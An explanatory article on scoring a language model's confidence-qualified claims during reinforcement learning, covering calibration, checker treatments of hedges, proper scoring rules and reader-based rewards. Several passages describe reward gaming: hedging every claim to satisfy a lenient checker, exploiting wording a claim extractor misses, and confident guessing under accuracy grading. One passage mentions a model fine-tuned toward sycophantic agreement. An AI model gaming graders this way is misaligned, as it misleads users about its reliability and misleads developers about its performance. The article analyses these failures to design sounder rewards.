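# Scoring Confidence-Qualified Claims in Long Answers with Proper Scoring Rules

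## Hedged claims and how ordinary grading treats them

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. If someone asks it for a biography of a little-known novelist, it may write four paragraphs containing dozens of factual claims, most of them right and a few invented, all in the same confident tone. It could instead attach a degree of confidence to each claim, using a word such as "probably" or a number such as "about 70% likely". Scoring confidence-qualified claims means rewarding a model during training for getting those degrees of confidence right.

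The training method is reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same request, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more probable. This cycle repeats many thousands of times. The adjustment depends only on the score, so training encourages the model to write "probably" if the word raises the score, but not if it leaves the score unchanged, however useful the word would be to a person.

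To score a long answer, researchers usually split it into claims, which are single statements that someone can judge true or false. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on training models to write factual long answers, treats an answer as a set of claims, each with a confidence between 0 and 1 from the model and a label of 1 (true) or 0 (false) from an external checker. The checker is often a second language model with access to search results or reference answers. Here, c is the stated confidence, y is the label, and p is the true probability, meaning how often claims of that kind are true. A hedge is any wording or number that lowers the confidence with which the model makes a claim.

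The label y = 0 often means that a search found no evidence either way, rather than that the claim is false. Annotators for *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) compared 320 claims from model answers with search results. The results supported 176 claims, contradicted 9, and were inconclusive for 135. The VeriScore metric counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported. A model trained on such labels therefore learns to predict how likely a search is to support a claim, which is close to, but not the same as, how likely the claim is to be true.

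### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often its claims are true, so that about 70% of the claims it gives 70% confidence are true. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked several OpenAI models to state their confidence in short factual answers as a percentage, and found that the models consistently overstated it.

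Here are ten claims from an imaginary answer about an imaginary novelist.

| Claim | Stated confidence (c) | Outcome (y) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She wrote novels | 90% | 1 |
| She wrote in Portuguese | 90% | 1 |
| She grew up in Porto | 90% | 1 |
| Her first novel appeared in 1978 | 90% | 1 |
| Her first novel won a national prize | 90% | 0 |
| She was born in 1949 | 60% | 0 |
| Her father was a printer | 60% | 1 |
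| She studied law | 60% | 0 |
| She worked as a teacher | 60% | 1 |
| She died in Lisbon | 60% | 0 |

Of the five claims at 90%, four are true, or 80%. Of the five at 60%, two are true, or 40%. The expected calibration error (ECE) groups claims into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its share of the claims:

ECE = (5/10) × |0.9 − 0.8| + (5/10) × |0.6 − 0.4| = 0.15

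Discrimination, which is separate from calibration, is how well the stated confidence separates true claims from false ones. A common measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. The table has 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of one true and one false claim. The true claim has the higher confidence in 12 of them and ties in 10, which gives 17/24, or about 0.71. A model that put 60% on all ten claims would have an ECE of zero, since six of the ten are true, but its AUROC would be 0.5, which is chance level.

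The hedges that models write unprompted predict errors only slightly better than chance. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2% of the time, so the hedges carried some information, but the AUROC was only 0.56 (chance is 0.5).

### One hedge, three treatments

If the novelist's biography contains the sentence "She was probably born in 1949", a checker that can answer only true or false can treat "probably" in three ways.

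A grader can ignore the hedging word and grade only the core claim, such as that a person was born in 1949. The model then gets full credit if the year is right and the full penalty if the person was born in 1948, just as if it had stated the year without a hedge.

A checker can keep the word "probably" and grade the whole sentence. But a birth certificate from 1948 doesn't quite refute "she was probably born in 1949", because the sentence means only that the evidence favored 1949. A lenient checker will accept nearly any claim in this form.

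The grader can instead set the sentence aside as uncheckable, so that it counts neither for nor against the model. The person who asked still reads the sentence and may come away believing the answer is 1949.

Suppose a claim earns 1 point if the checker counts it true and loses 1 point if false. A flat claim then earns 2p − 1 points on average. The last column applies the same treatments to the ten claims above, with hedges on the five claims at 60%.

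| Wording and treatment | Average points, p = 0.9 | Average points, p = 0.4 | Claims counted true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No hedge | 0.8 | −0.2 | 6 of 10 |
| Hedge, checker ignores it | 0.8 | −0.2 | 6 of 10 |
| Hedge, checker accepts the sentence | 1 | 1 | 9 of 10 |
| Hedge, checker drops the sentence | 0 | 0 | 4 of 5 |

A checker that ignores hedges gives the model no reward for using them and discards what they indicate about accuracy. For a question-answering system built on a Qwen model, *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) sorted answers by the hedge in them. Answers with "I am confident" or "certainly" were right 79.9% of the time, those with "I believe" or "likely" 41.7%, and those with "not sure" or "possibly" 28.3%. A checker that ignores hedges penalizes a wrong answer from the last group as much as one from the first.

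If a checker accepts hedged sentences, the best policy is to hedge everything, including the novelist's language and profession. If the checker drops hedged claims instead, the best policy depends on the scoring. Under the points scheme, a hedge raises the expected score when the claim is more likely false than true and lowers it otherwise. If the score is the share of counted claims that are true, a hedge helps when the claim is less likely to be true than the rest of the answer. Either way, the model can include its weakest guesses without risk.

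### What current evaluations do

SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions that Wei and colleagues built at OpenAI, grades answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Under its grading instructions, an answer that contradicts the reference is incorrect "even if the contradiction is hedged". A model that correctly names Barack Obama's children gets full marks even if it adds that it would have to double-check, while a model that suggests a child may be called James gets none. Numbers are an exception. If the reference answer is 120,000, "100k" is incorrect but "around 100k" counts as not attempted, so a model can avoid an incorrect grade by approximating a number but not by adding "probably" to a wrong answer.

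*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) kept this treatment in a cleaned-up version of the benchmark and tightened the rule for answers that list several candidates. Such an answer must eventually commit to one candidate, or it counts as not attempted. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) adopts the same scheme with small changes. Both publications use "hedging" to mean the share of questions a model does not attempt, not the practice of answering with a qualification.

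Evaluations of long answers are more divided. VeriScore leans towards dropping hedged claims. Song and colleagues instruct its extraction model to leave out hypotheticals, subjunctives, opinions and advice, because earlier metrics (FActScore and SAFE) extracted everything. Under those metrics, a figure of speech comparing a plant pigment to a superhero's cape could count against a model as an unsupported fact. In one of VeriScore's worked examples, the extractor keeps a quotation from the basketball player Kevin Garnett and discards the remark that the sport's history "might have been different". But that remark is a counterfactual, and the published instructions do not settle how to treat "she was probably born in 1949", so one extractor might strip the hedge while another skips the sentence. The extraction prompt in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which describes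 a training method for factual long answers, keeps only "verifiable objective claims" and leaves the same question open.

VeriScore does limit the protection that hedging gives. It takes the harmonic mean of two terms. The first is the share of claims that are supported, and the second is the number of supported claims divided by a target K, capped at 1. K is the median number of claims in answers from that domain. For the ten claims above, flat wording scores 0.75 whether K is 4 or 6. If the extractor drops the five uncertain claims, the score rises to 0.89 when K is 4 and falls to 0.73 when K is 6. The second term therefore doesn't penalize hedging if the remaining claims include at least K supported ones.

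*NewsBench* (2026), an evaluation of AI news reporting, comes closest to the second treatment. It requires each extracted claim to preserve the meaning of the original answer, "without omission or addition", before a checker decides whether the evidence supports it. Read literally, this rule keeps "probably" in the claim. The checker must still judge how leniently to treat the word, and people differ on such judgements too. One of Song and colleagues' annotators refused to count a claim that parents "can" choose a child's traits as supported, because the search results showed only that they "could"; the other two accepted it.

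These choices matter more when the metrics are used to train models as well as rank them. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses VeriScore as its main measure of long answers and, for one of its comparison models, as the reward in reinforcement learning. A model trained this way can learn to use any wording that the extractor misses.

### Why accuracy grading rewards guessing

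*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes a simpler problem that underlies the treatment of hedges, which is that ordinary grading rewards guessing over admitting ignorance. Suppose a question earns 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model whose best guess has probability p of being right expects p points from guessing and 0 from declining. Even picking a birthday at random, with p = 1/365, has a higher expected score than declining. Under such grading, abstaining is never a best response, whatever the test-taker believes, because some answer is correct and the list of possible answers is finite, so at least one of them has a chance above zero.

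Ranking by accuracy on SimpleQA puts OpenAI's o4-mini ahead of GPT-5-mini, even though o4-mini gave far more wrong answers. It answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly because it declined to answer most questions. Kalai and colleagues also reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even on WildBench, by their reading of its ten-point scale, "I don't know" may score below an answer containing invented facts.

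They then tried a simple safeguard on four leading models, in which the model answers twice and declines if the two answers disagree. It reduced both wrong answers and accuracy in all four (for Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy fell from 0.71 to 0.61), so a developer who watches only accuracy would reject it. This is evidence about the incentive, but it doesn't show how often developers have turned such safeguards down, and a benchmark influences a model's habits through many decisions about data and methods. A right-or-wrong training reward influences them much more directly. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, point out that when refusing counts as failure, such a reward favours a guess whenever the chance of being right is above zero.

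The argument compares guessing with declining to answer, and is less useful for deciding how a model should word its guess. If the checker ignores hedges, "1949" and "probably 1949" have the same expected score, p, the probability that the year is correct. Accuracy grading therefore rewards the model for naming a year, whether or not it adds "probably". Kalai and colleagues call their three-way scheme of correct, incorrect and abstain "deliberately simple", and would like evaluations to extend to phrases such as "I would guess".

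### Refusing is the cruder remedy

One response is to teach models to decline to answer when unsure. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can always abstain. Kalai and colleagues propose including the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that answering improves the expected score only when the model's confidence is above a chosen threshold.

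Declining to answer prevents the error but discards whatever the model knew. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li et al., 2024) gives the example of a model writing a clinical note for a doctor. If the model is unsure of the diagnosis and declines to give one, the doctor learns nothing. If it gives condition A a 60% probability and lists B and C as possibilities, the doctor can order a test to distinguish them or choose a treatment that is safe for all three. A model that declines also decides for the doctor how much confidence is enough, even though that depends on what the doctor is about to do.

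Wu and colleagues found that replacing a single claim in a long answer with "I don't know" often leaves the text incoherent, because later steps depend on earlier ones, so they keep the full answer and highlight the uncertain claims. Refusing the whole answer is worse. When Luo and colleagues applied abstention training to Qwen3-4B, its average VeriScore over five benchmarks fell from 60.6 to 37.9, and for Llama-3.1-8B it fell from 61.5 to 24.2. VeriScore gives zero to an answer with no supported claims, so refusals were bound to lower the average, but the size of the drop suggests that they also discarded much usable material.

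Kalai and colleagues note that in many applications it may be better to withhold a doubtful answer than to show it with a low confidence number, particularly to people who disregard such warnings. But withholding the answer also discards the number, which anyone could otherwise use to get the same effect as a refusal by ignoring claims below a threshold.

A model will state that number honestly only if the reward favors honesty. A claim marked "probably" would have to score lower than a flat statement when the claim is true and higher when it is false, by amounts that make the model's actual degree of belief the best confidence to report. Proper scoring rules have this property for a single forecast of a single event, because their average reward is highest when the stated confidence c equals the model's degree of belief p. Can a reward built on these rules also score hedges correctly in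 an answer with dozens of claims, where the model also chooses which claims to make?

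## Proper scoring rules and the price of a hedge

Start with a single claim that is already in the answer, so that the model has only its confidence left to choose. The model states c, the checker returns y, and the model receives a reward S(c, y). With a true probability of p, stating c earns on average

p × S(c, 1) + (1 − p) × S(c, 0)

The rule S is proper if, for every p, no stated confidence c gives a higher average score than c = p. It is strictly proper if every other c gives a lower average score. These definitions follow the technical report *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005). Band and colleagues draw on the journal article that followed it (Gneiting and Raftery, 2007) when they define such rules for training language models.

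A scoring rule must be strictly proper, not just proper, to guarantee that a model that is 70% confident gets a better expected score for stating 70% than for stating any other figure. A checker that ignores hedges gives the same score for every c, so it is proper only because the honest report does as well as any other. Gneiting and Raftery give a less trivial example, the zero-one score, which gives credit whenever the outcome that the forecaster thought more likely occurs, so 51% and 99% always get the same score.

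### The Brier and log scores

The first of the two standard rules comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that forecasters could do well under existing scoring systems by "hedging" or "playing the system", that is, by forecasting something other than what they expected. (This differs from hedging a claim to lower its confidence.) Brier proposed asking for a probability and penalizing the squared gap between it and what happened.

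With a minus sign, so that higher is better, the Brier score for one claim is −(c − y)². Its average is

−p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = −(c − p)² − p(1 − p)

The last term does not contain c. The term before it is zero at c = p and negative everywhere else, so the rule is strictly proper.

The log score is ln c if the claim is true and ln(1 − c) if it is false. Its average is p ln c + (1 − p) ln(1 − c), and the slope of that average as c changes is

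p/c − (1 − p)/(1 − c) = (p − c) / (c(1 − c))

The slope is positive when c is below p and negative when c is above it. The average therefore rises until c = p and then falls, so this rule is also strictly proper. (If p is exactly 0 or 1, the best report is that endpoint.) Gneiting and Raftery trace the log score to Good in 1952. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces the general theory from McCarthy's 1956 characterization of proper rules, through Savage's 1971 use of them as a foundation for subjective probability, to Gneiting and Raftery.

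Brier's example uses ten actual forecasts of rain. It rained on 3 of the 10 occasions, so a forecaster who can't tell the occasions apart does best by saying 30% every time. On Brier's original scale, which counts both rain and no rain, lower scores are better. Saying 30% every time scores 0.42, and saying 20% every time scores 0.44. The actual forecasts, which did distinguish between occasions, scored 0.19.

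The sum of proper scores is also a proper score. If an answer contains forty claims and its reward is the sum of their Brier scores, the best policy is still to give each claim its own p, as long as the set of claims is fixed.

### What a misstatement costs

The price of misreporting is the average score for stating p minus the average score for stating c. Gneiting and Raftery call it the divergence of the rule. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call it the miscalibration penalty. The Brier price follows directly from the proof above:

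Brier price = (c − p)²

Log price = p ln(p/c) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − c))

The second formula is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

| True probability (p) | Stated confidence (c) | Brier price | Log price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.0025 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 1.18 |
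| 0.6 | 1 | 0.16 | infinite |

A model that attaches "probably, about 60%" to a claim it has a 90% chance of getting right loses 0.09 in Brier score. One that attaches 99% to a claim it has a 60% chance of getting right loses 0.15. The log score losses are much further apart, at 0.23 and 1.18, because the log score heavily penalizes near-certainty in a false claim.

The second and third rows swap the stated and true probabilities. The swap changes the penalty for misstating the probability under the log score but not under the Brier score. Savage showed in 1971 that if swapping the two numbers never changes the penalty, the penalty must be proportional to (c − p)². This symmetry isn't necessarily desirable. A doctor may well prefer a model that understates its confidence to one that overstates it by the same amount.

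The infinite penalty is a practical problem because one false claim stated at 100% would outweigh everything else in the training batch. Experimenters faced the same problem with human participants who scored negative infinity. Decision Science News, a blog on decision research, reports that Winkler, in 1971, treated any probability below 0.001 as 0.001, which makes the worst possible score ln 0.001, or about −6.9.

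Small misstatements have the opposite problem, because they barely change the expected score. If p is 0.9, a model that states 85% instead of 90% does worse by an average of 0.0025 per claim under the Brier score. On a single claim, stating 90% instead of 85% gains 0.0125 if the claim is true and loses 0.0875 if it is false. This difference has a standard deviation of 0.03, so a training run needs about 144 such claims before the average gain even equals its standard error. A proof of strict propriety establishes where the expected score is highest, but not how strongly training will push a model towards that point. Band and colleagues also note that propriety alone guarantees nothing about the usual measures of calibration for a model that is only near the maximum, though they add that optimizing these scores does tend to calibrate classifiers in practice.

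### The cost of an honest hedge

People who worry that proper scoring "makes hedging costly" could mean two things. The penalty in the table applies to a dishonest hedge, where the model states less confidence than it has grounds for. An honest hedge avoids that penalty but still scores lower than knowing the answer would.

The ten claims about the imaginary novelist, five at 90% and five at 60%, show both kinds of loss. Their average Brier score is −0.225. Stating 80% and 40%, the actual shares of true claims, would have given −0.200, so misreporting lowered the score by 0.025. The remaining loss of 0.200 comes from failing to identify which claims in each group were false. A model that identified them all with certainty would have scored 0. A model that could not distinguish the two groups would do best by putting 60% on every claim. It would score −0.240, slightly worse than the overconfident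 model, which could distinguish them.

The model cannot avoid the second penalty by rewording the claim. An honest 60% claim averages −0.24, and restating it as a certainty lowers the average to −0.40. The model can improve the average only by learning more or by leaving the claim out, which is a choice about what to claim rather than how to word it.

A different strictly proper rule would not remove this cost either. Let G(p) be the average score of an honest report when the true probability is p. For the Brier score, G(p) = −p(1 − p), a curve that is 0 at both ends and dips to −0.25 in the middle. Gneiting and Raftery, making rigorous a result of Savage's, prove that a rule is strictly proper exactly when this curve is strictly convex, meaning that it sags below the straight line between any two of its points, and when the payments come from its tangents. (The theorem needs a mild technical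 condition, that scores are finite except where the forecaster ruled out what happened.) To build a rule, draw any such curve. When the model states c, draw the line that touches the curve at c. The height of that line at p = 1 is the payment if the claim is true, and its height at p = 0 is the payment if the claim is false:

S(c, 1) = G(c) + (1 − c)G′(c)

S(c, 0) = G(c) − cG′(c)

The average score is then the height of the line at the true p. The line touches the curve at c and lies below it everywhere else, so the average is highest when c = p. For any other c, the vertical gap between the line and the curve at p is the average score lost by misreporting.

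The same curve shows how much score a model loses by being uncertain. A model that always knew whether the claim was true would average pG(1) + (1 − p)G(0), which is a point on the straight line joining the two ends of the curve. An honest but uncertain model averages G(p), which lies below that line because G is strictly convex. Every strictly proper rule therefore gives an honest 60% a lower average score than knowledge. The strict convexity that causes this gap also gives the model its incentive to be honest.

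### Why the absolute gap fails

Squaring the gap can look like an arbitrary choice. It seems just as natural to penalize the plain distance between confidence and outcome, −|c − y|, which is also 0 for a perfect forecast and gets worse as the forecast moves away from the truth. But its average is

−p(1 − c) − (1 − p)c = −p + (2p − 1)c

This is a straight line in c, so its highest point is at one end. If p is above 0.5, the best report is 1, and if p is below 0.5, the best report is 0. With p = 0.7, a model that honestly states 70% loses 0.42 on average, but it would lose only 0.30 if it dropped the hedge and stated 100%.

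This is because the median of the outcome y minimizes the average absolute gap, while the mean minimizes the average squared gap. Since y is always 0 or 1, its mean is p and its median is whichever value is more common.

*A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017), a philosophy paper on what makes beliefs valuable, gives a starker example. An urn holds a red, a green and a blue ball, and someone draws one at random. A person who gives each color a probability of 1/3 has a total absolute gap of 4/3, whichever ball is drawn. A person who gives all three colors a probability of 0, which is absurd, has a total gap of 1 and scores better. With squared gaps, the totals are 2/3 and 1, so the first person scores better.

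The mistake still turns up in work on language models. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, rewarded a model for agreeing with planted wrong answers to test whether this kind of training damages calibration. (The measured damage was small and not statistically significant.) As a possible remedy, the paper proposes penalizing the absolute gap between the model's probability for its chosen option and that option's correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Sahoo notes that this penalty is smallest when confidence exactly matches correctness, which is true for any single question. But the model has to set its confidence before its answer is graded. Averaged over questions where it is right 70% of the time, the penalty falls as confidence moves from 70% to 100%, so it encourages the confidence inflation that Sahoo wanted to prevent. The paper only sketches the idea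 and does not train with it.

Ma and colleagues (2026) use a similar reward based on the absolute gap between confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy, which Tan and colleagues also classify as improper. How much harm this does probably depends on the smoothing, since the median of a good running estimate of p would be near p, unlike the median of a single 0-or-1 outcome.

### From a decision to a score

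There is a way to arrive at the squared gap without choosing it. It begins with the instruction that OpenAI proposed for tests of language models: answer only if you are more than t confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). The suggested thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9 (the paper misprints the 3 as a 2). A model with probability p of being right expects, from answering,

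p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected gain from answering is positive when p is above t, zero when they are equal and negative when p is below t. With t = 0.75, a model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% likely to be right loses 0.2 on average.

The threshold reflects the relative losses from two mistakes. In Levinstein's example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day loses 2 units, and being caught in the rain without one loses 3 more than having it. Carrying the umbrella is worthwhile when the chance of rain is above 2/(2 + 3), or 40%. Someone who will face only this decision needs to know only whether the chance is above 40%, because 41% and 95% lead to the same action. A reward based on a single threshold is therefore proper but not strictly proper.

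One response is to vary the threshold during training and tell the model what it is each time. Wu and colleagues tried this, drawing t at random between 0 and 1, but the model refused about equally often whatever threshold the prompt contained. They attributed this to the noise of training on many thresholds at once. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced the failure more specifically to the training algorithm, GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose that half of the answers in a group are right and half are wrong. At t = 0.5 their rewards are 1 and −1, and at t = 0.9 they are 1 and −9. After the subtraction and division, both pairs become 1 and −1, so the training signal is the same for a small penalty as for a large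 one. The threshold affects the signal only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and refusals, and such groups were rare.

He and colleagues removed the division, which exposed a second problem. The penalty grows without limit as t approaches 1 (at t = 0.99 it is 99), so questions with high thresholds can dominate training. Multiplying all three rewards by 1 − t fixes this. A right answer then scores 1 − t, a wrong one scores −t, and the expected gain from answering is p − t, which has the same sign as before. Using the scaled rewards from the start made it harder for the model to learn when to refuse, so they began with the original penalty and moved gradually to the scaled one. As the threshold in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the refusal rate of a model built on Qwen3-4B-Base rose from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks, and accuracy on the questions it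 answered rose from about 68% to 81%. That accuracy is still short of the 90% set by the strictest instruction.

The other response, which Wu and colleagues adopted after their first attempt failed, is to leave t out of the prompt. The model states its confidence c once. The grader then imagines every possible threshold, counts the model as answering whenever c is at least t and as abstaining otherwise, and averages the payments. Take the scaled payments and double them, so that a right answer earns 2(1 − t) and a wrong one loses 2t. Only thresholds from 0 to c contribute, because the model abstains at the rest and earns nothing. If t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the averages are

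If the claim is true: ∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) dt = 2c − c²

If the claim is false: −∫₀ᶜ 2t dt = −c²

Both cases fit in one formula, 2cy − c². Since y is 0 or 1, y² equals y, and the formula can also be written as y − (c − y)². That is the Brier score, signed so that higher is better, plus 1 point if the claim is true.

The extra point does not affect which c is best. *The geometry of proper scoring rules* treats two scores as equivalent if they differ only by a fixed positive factor and a term that depends only on the outcome. The extra term matters once training can change the answer as well as the confidence. A factor that depends on the outcomes can make a proper score improper. Meteorologists often report skill scores, which divide a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the improvement a perfect forecast would have made, and Gneiting and Raftery warn that these are generally improper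 even when the underlying score is proper.

Levinstein describes a bet that makes the same average easier to picture. A ticket pays $2 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, and someone offers it at a random price between $0 and $2. A buyer who trusts the stated confidence c accepts any price up to 2c, and the average profit is 2cy − c² dollars. If the true probability is 0.9 and the model says 60%, the buyer turns down every ticket priced between $1.20 and $1.80, although each is worth $1.80 on average. The average loss from missing these tickets is 9 cents, which is the 0.09 in the table of prices. If the true probability is 0.6 and the model says 99%, the buyer overpays for tickets priced between $1.20 and $1.98 and loses 15 cents on average. The Brier price of a misstatement is the average loss to someone who acts on it without knowing the stakes in advance.

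### Other weightings of the threshold

The thresholds need not count equally. Suppose the scaled payments (1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one) have weight w(t). Stating c = p still leads to the right decision at every threshold, so the weighted average is proper for any w that is never negative. If w is positive throughout, the average is strictly proper, because any other c leads to the wrong decision at all the thresholds between c and p. Levinstein credits this construction to Schervish, whose theorem appeared in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989). The theorem also shows the converse, that every proper rule for a true-or-false claim, apart from some irregular cases, is a weighted average of this kind, so choosing a scoring rule means choosing which decisions matter most.

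| Weight on threshold t | Resulting rule | Where mistakes count most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| constant | Brier score | equally everywhere |
| 1/(t(1 − t)) | log score | near 0 and 1 |
| the same, but zero below ε and above 1 − ε | clipped log score | near 0 and 1, up to the cut-offs |
| 1/(2t² − 2t + 1)^(3/2) | spherical score | near 0.5 |
| 1/(1 − t) | Brier–log hybrid | near 1 |

Wu and colleagues trained with the clipped log score. With the weight 1/(t(1 − t)) between ε and 1 − ε, the average for a true claim is ln(c/ε), and for a false one it is ln((1 − c)/(1 − ε)). Wu and colleagues divide both by ln((1 − ε)/ε), which keeps the reward between −1 and 1. If ε is 0.01, a claim stated at 99% or more gets 1 if true and −1 if false, and a claim stated at 1% or less gets 0 either way. Clipping removes the infinite penalty, but the score is no longer strictly proper near the ends. A claim that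 is 99.9% likely to be true has the same expected reward whether the model states 99%, 99.9% or 100%.

The last row of the table comes from averaging the original penalty, t/(1 − t), unscaled. Tan and colleagues show that the resulting rule gives a score of c for a true claim and c + ln(1 − c) for a false one. Leaving the penalty unscaled is also a choice of weighting. It favors high thresholds and penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. When p is 0.6, stating 80% lowers the expected score by about 0.077 compared with stating 60%, while stating 40% lowers it by about 0.038. Under the Brier score, the reduction is 0.04 in both cases.

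Wu and colleagues used AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, to compare models trained with the uniform and clipped log weightings. The uniform weighting gave the lower calibration error (0.032 against 0.075, using a smoothed form of ECE). The log weighting did better on a measure of how much the ratio of right to wrong answers improves when the model may abstain (1.32 against 1.15 on a log scale). That is roughly what the theory would predict, since the log weighting emphasizes the strictest thresholds. But they trained the uniform model with the PPO algorithm and the log model with GRPO, which was more stable for the log reward, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the weighting from that of the algorithm.

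Levinstein argues that the right weighting depends on the claim. For the risk that a house burns down within a year, the difference between 1% and 0.01% matters a lot to someone buying insurance, which suggests something like the log score. The log score is not a perfect fit, though, because further precision is useless below one in a million. For rain, most decisions depend on whether the chance is above or below roughly one half, so the spherical score fits better. Some claims, such as whether the number of grains of sand in the Sahara is odd, will hardly ever affect a decision and should get almost no weight.

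The same reasoning applies to the claims in a long answer. Because a positively weighted sum of proper scores is also proper, a reward could count a drug dose ten times as heavily as the year the drug came to market, and reporting true confidence would still give the highest expected score on both. It is hard to know which claims a reader will act on, and how confident the reader would need to be to act.

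## Scoring an answer by what a reader can predict from it

One way around that difficulty is to score a reader's predictions instead of the claims. The reader reads the answer, then gets a question on the same topic and assigns a probability to each possible reply. A proper scoring rule scores those probabilities, and the score becomes the reward for the model that wrote the answer. Band and colleagues introduced this design in 2024. To their knowledge, it was the first method to produce calibrated confidence statements in the text of long answers with many claims.

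### Calibration relative to a reader

Suppose the biography of the imaginary novelist says there is about a 60% chance that she died in Lisbon. If a reader who takes the text at face value is later asked where she died, they give Lisbon 60% and spread the other 40% over everywhere else. If the same reader is asked what language she wrote in, they rely on a different sentence and give Portuguese 90%.

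Band and colleagues call a model linguistically calibrated with respect to a reader if the probabilities that the reader forms from the model's texts are calibrated. The definition has stronger and weaker versions. Distribution calibration requires that, across the questions where the reader gives 60% to A, 30% to B and 10% to C, the right answers are A, B and C in those proportions. Confidence calibration is weaker and applies only to the reader's top answer, so top answers held at 60% must be right 60% of the time.

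Scoring an answer by what a reader can predict from it avoids having to give the whole paragraph one confidence. A biography with six true claims and four false ones is neither true nor false, so it's unclear what "60% confident" would mean for it. Under an earlier definition by Mielke and colleagues (2022), the stated confidence must match the chance that the answer is right, which works only if the answer makes a single claim. A reader can instead use the part of the text that bears on each question. The two definitions agree when the answer makes only one claim.

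The drawback is that calibration now depends on the reader as well as the text. If a reader takes ten points off every percentage, the model scores best by overstating every percentage by ten points. The reward is highest for whatever wording leads this particular reader to the right probability, and that wording is honest only if the reader understands words the way other people do.

### What the definition promises for decisions

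People act on their probabilities. Band and colleagues use a theorem by Zhao and colleagues (2021) that matches each kind of calibration to a family of decisions. For decisions in that family, a reader with calibrated probabilities does best on average by choosing the action with the lowest expected loss, and can calculate the average loss before seeing any outcomes.

Confidence calibration covers decisions in which the reader either gives an answer or says "I don't know". For example, suppose an encyclopedia editor loses 1 by printing a wrong place of death for the novelist and 0.3 by leaving it blank. By the threshold test from the previous section, the editor should fill in the place of death when the confidence is above 70%. If the texts are calibrated for this editor, no other cut-off does better on average, and entries filled in at 80% confidence will lose 0.2 on average.

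In the paper's motivating example, a doctor must choose a treatment when A is the most likely diagnosis but B and C are also possible. The choice can depend on the probabilities of all three, so it requires distribution calibration, which the paper describes as very difficult to achieve in practice. The experiments measure the ECE of the reader's top answer, which estimates only confidence calibration. They are therefore evidence about when to trust an answer, and much weaker evidence about the doctor's choice of treatment. Because they measure probabilities and not decisions, only the theorem supports the link between calibration and better decisions.

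The guarantees also hold only on average over a set of questions, so a model calibrated over thousands of trivia questions could still be overconfident on the questions a particular person asks.

### Teaching the model to hedge at all

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already sometimes writes, so the model must first learn to write phrases like "I estimate a 30% chance". Band and colleagues worked with Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, and TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions and answers. They used a commercial language model to turn each quiz question into an open request. For example, one request was for a paragraph about a classic book whose young hero hides in an apple barrel on a ship. The researchers left the quiz answer, *Treasure Island*, out of the prompt and later used it to score the paragraph.

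For each of 10,000 such prompts, Llama wrote eight paragraphs. Claude 2 then merged them into one summary, with confidence statements, some in percentages and others in words, that reflected how often each claim recurred. If about 90% of the samples name the band Alt-J and 5% name Blur, the summary should give Alt-J about 90% and Blur about 5%. These percentages are illustrative, since frequencies from eight samples come in steps of 12.5 points. Training Llama to reproduce the summaries taught it to write a hedged paragraph without first generating eight samples.

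Recurrence measures how consistent a model is, though, not how often it is right. If Llama makes the same mistake in all eight paragraphs, the summary presents the mistake as nearly certain. Correcting this requires a comparison with the true answers, which the reinforcement learning adds.

### The learned reader

Training ran for 1,500 steps of 512 paragraphs each, or 768,000 paragraphs. Human readers would have been far too slow and a commercial model too expensive, so Band and colleagues trained a substitute reader on forecasts that Claude 2 made for paragraphs on 20,000 other questions. They instructed Claude 2 to base each forecast only on the paragraph.

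The substitute has two parts, because any string of text could be an answer and no model can output a probability for every string. An extractor, built on the 3-billion-parameter model RedPajama, takes the question and the paragraph and lists every candidate answer. A forecaster, built on the Llama model that had just learned to hedge, then gives each candidate a probability, and answers not on the list get a probability of zero.

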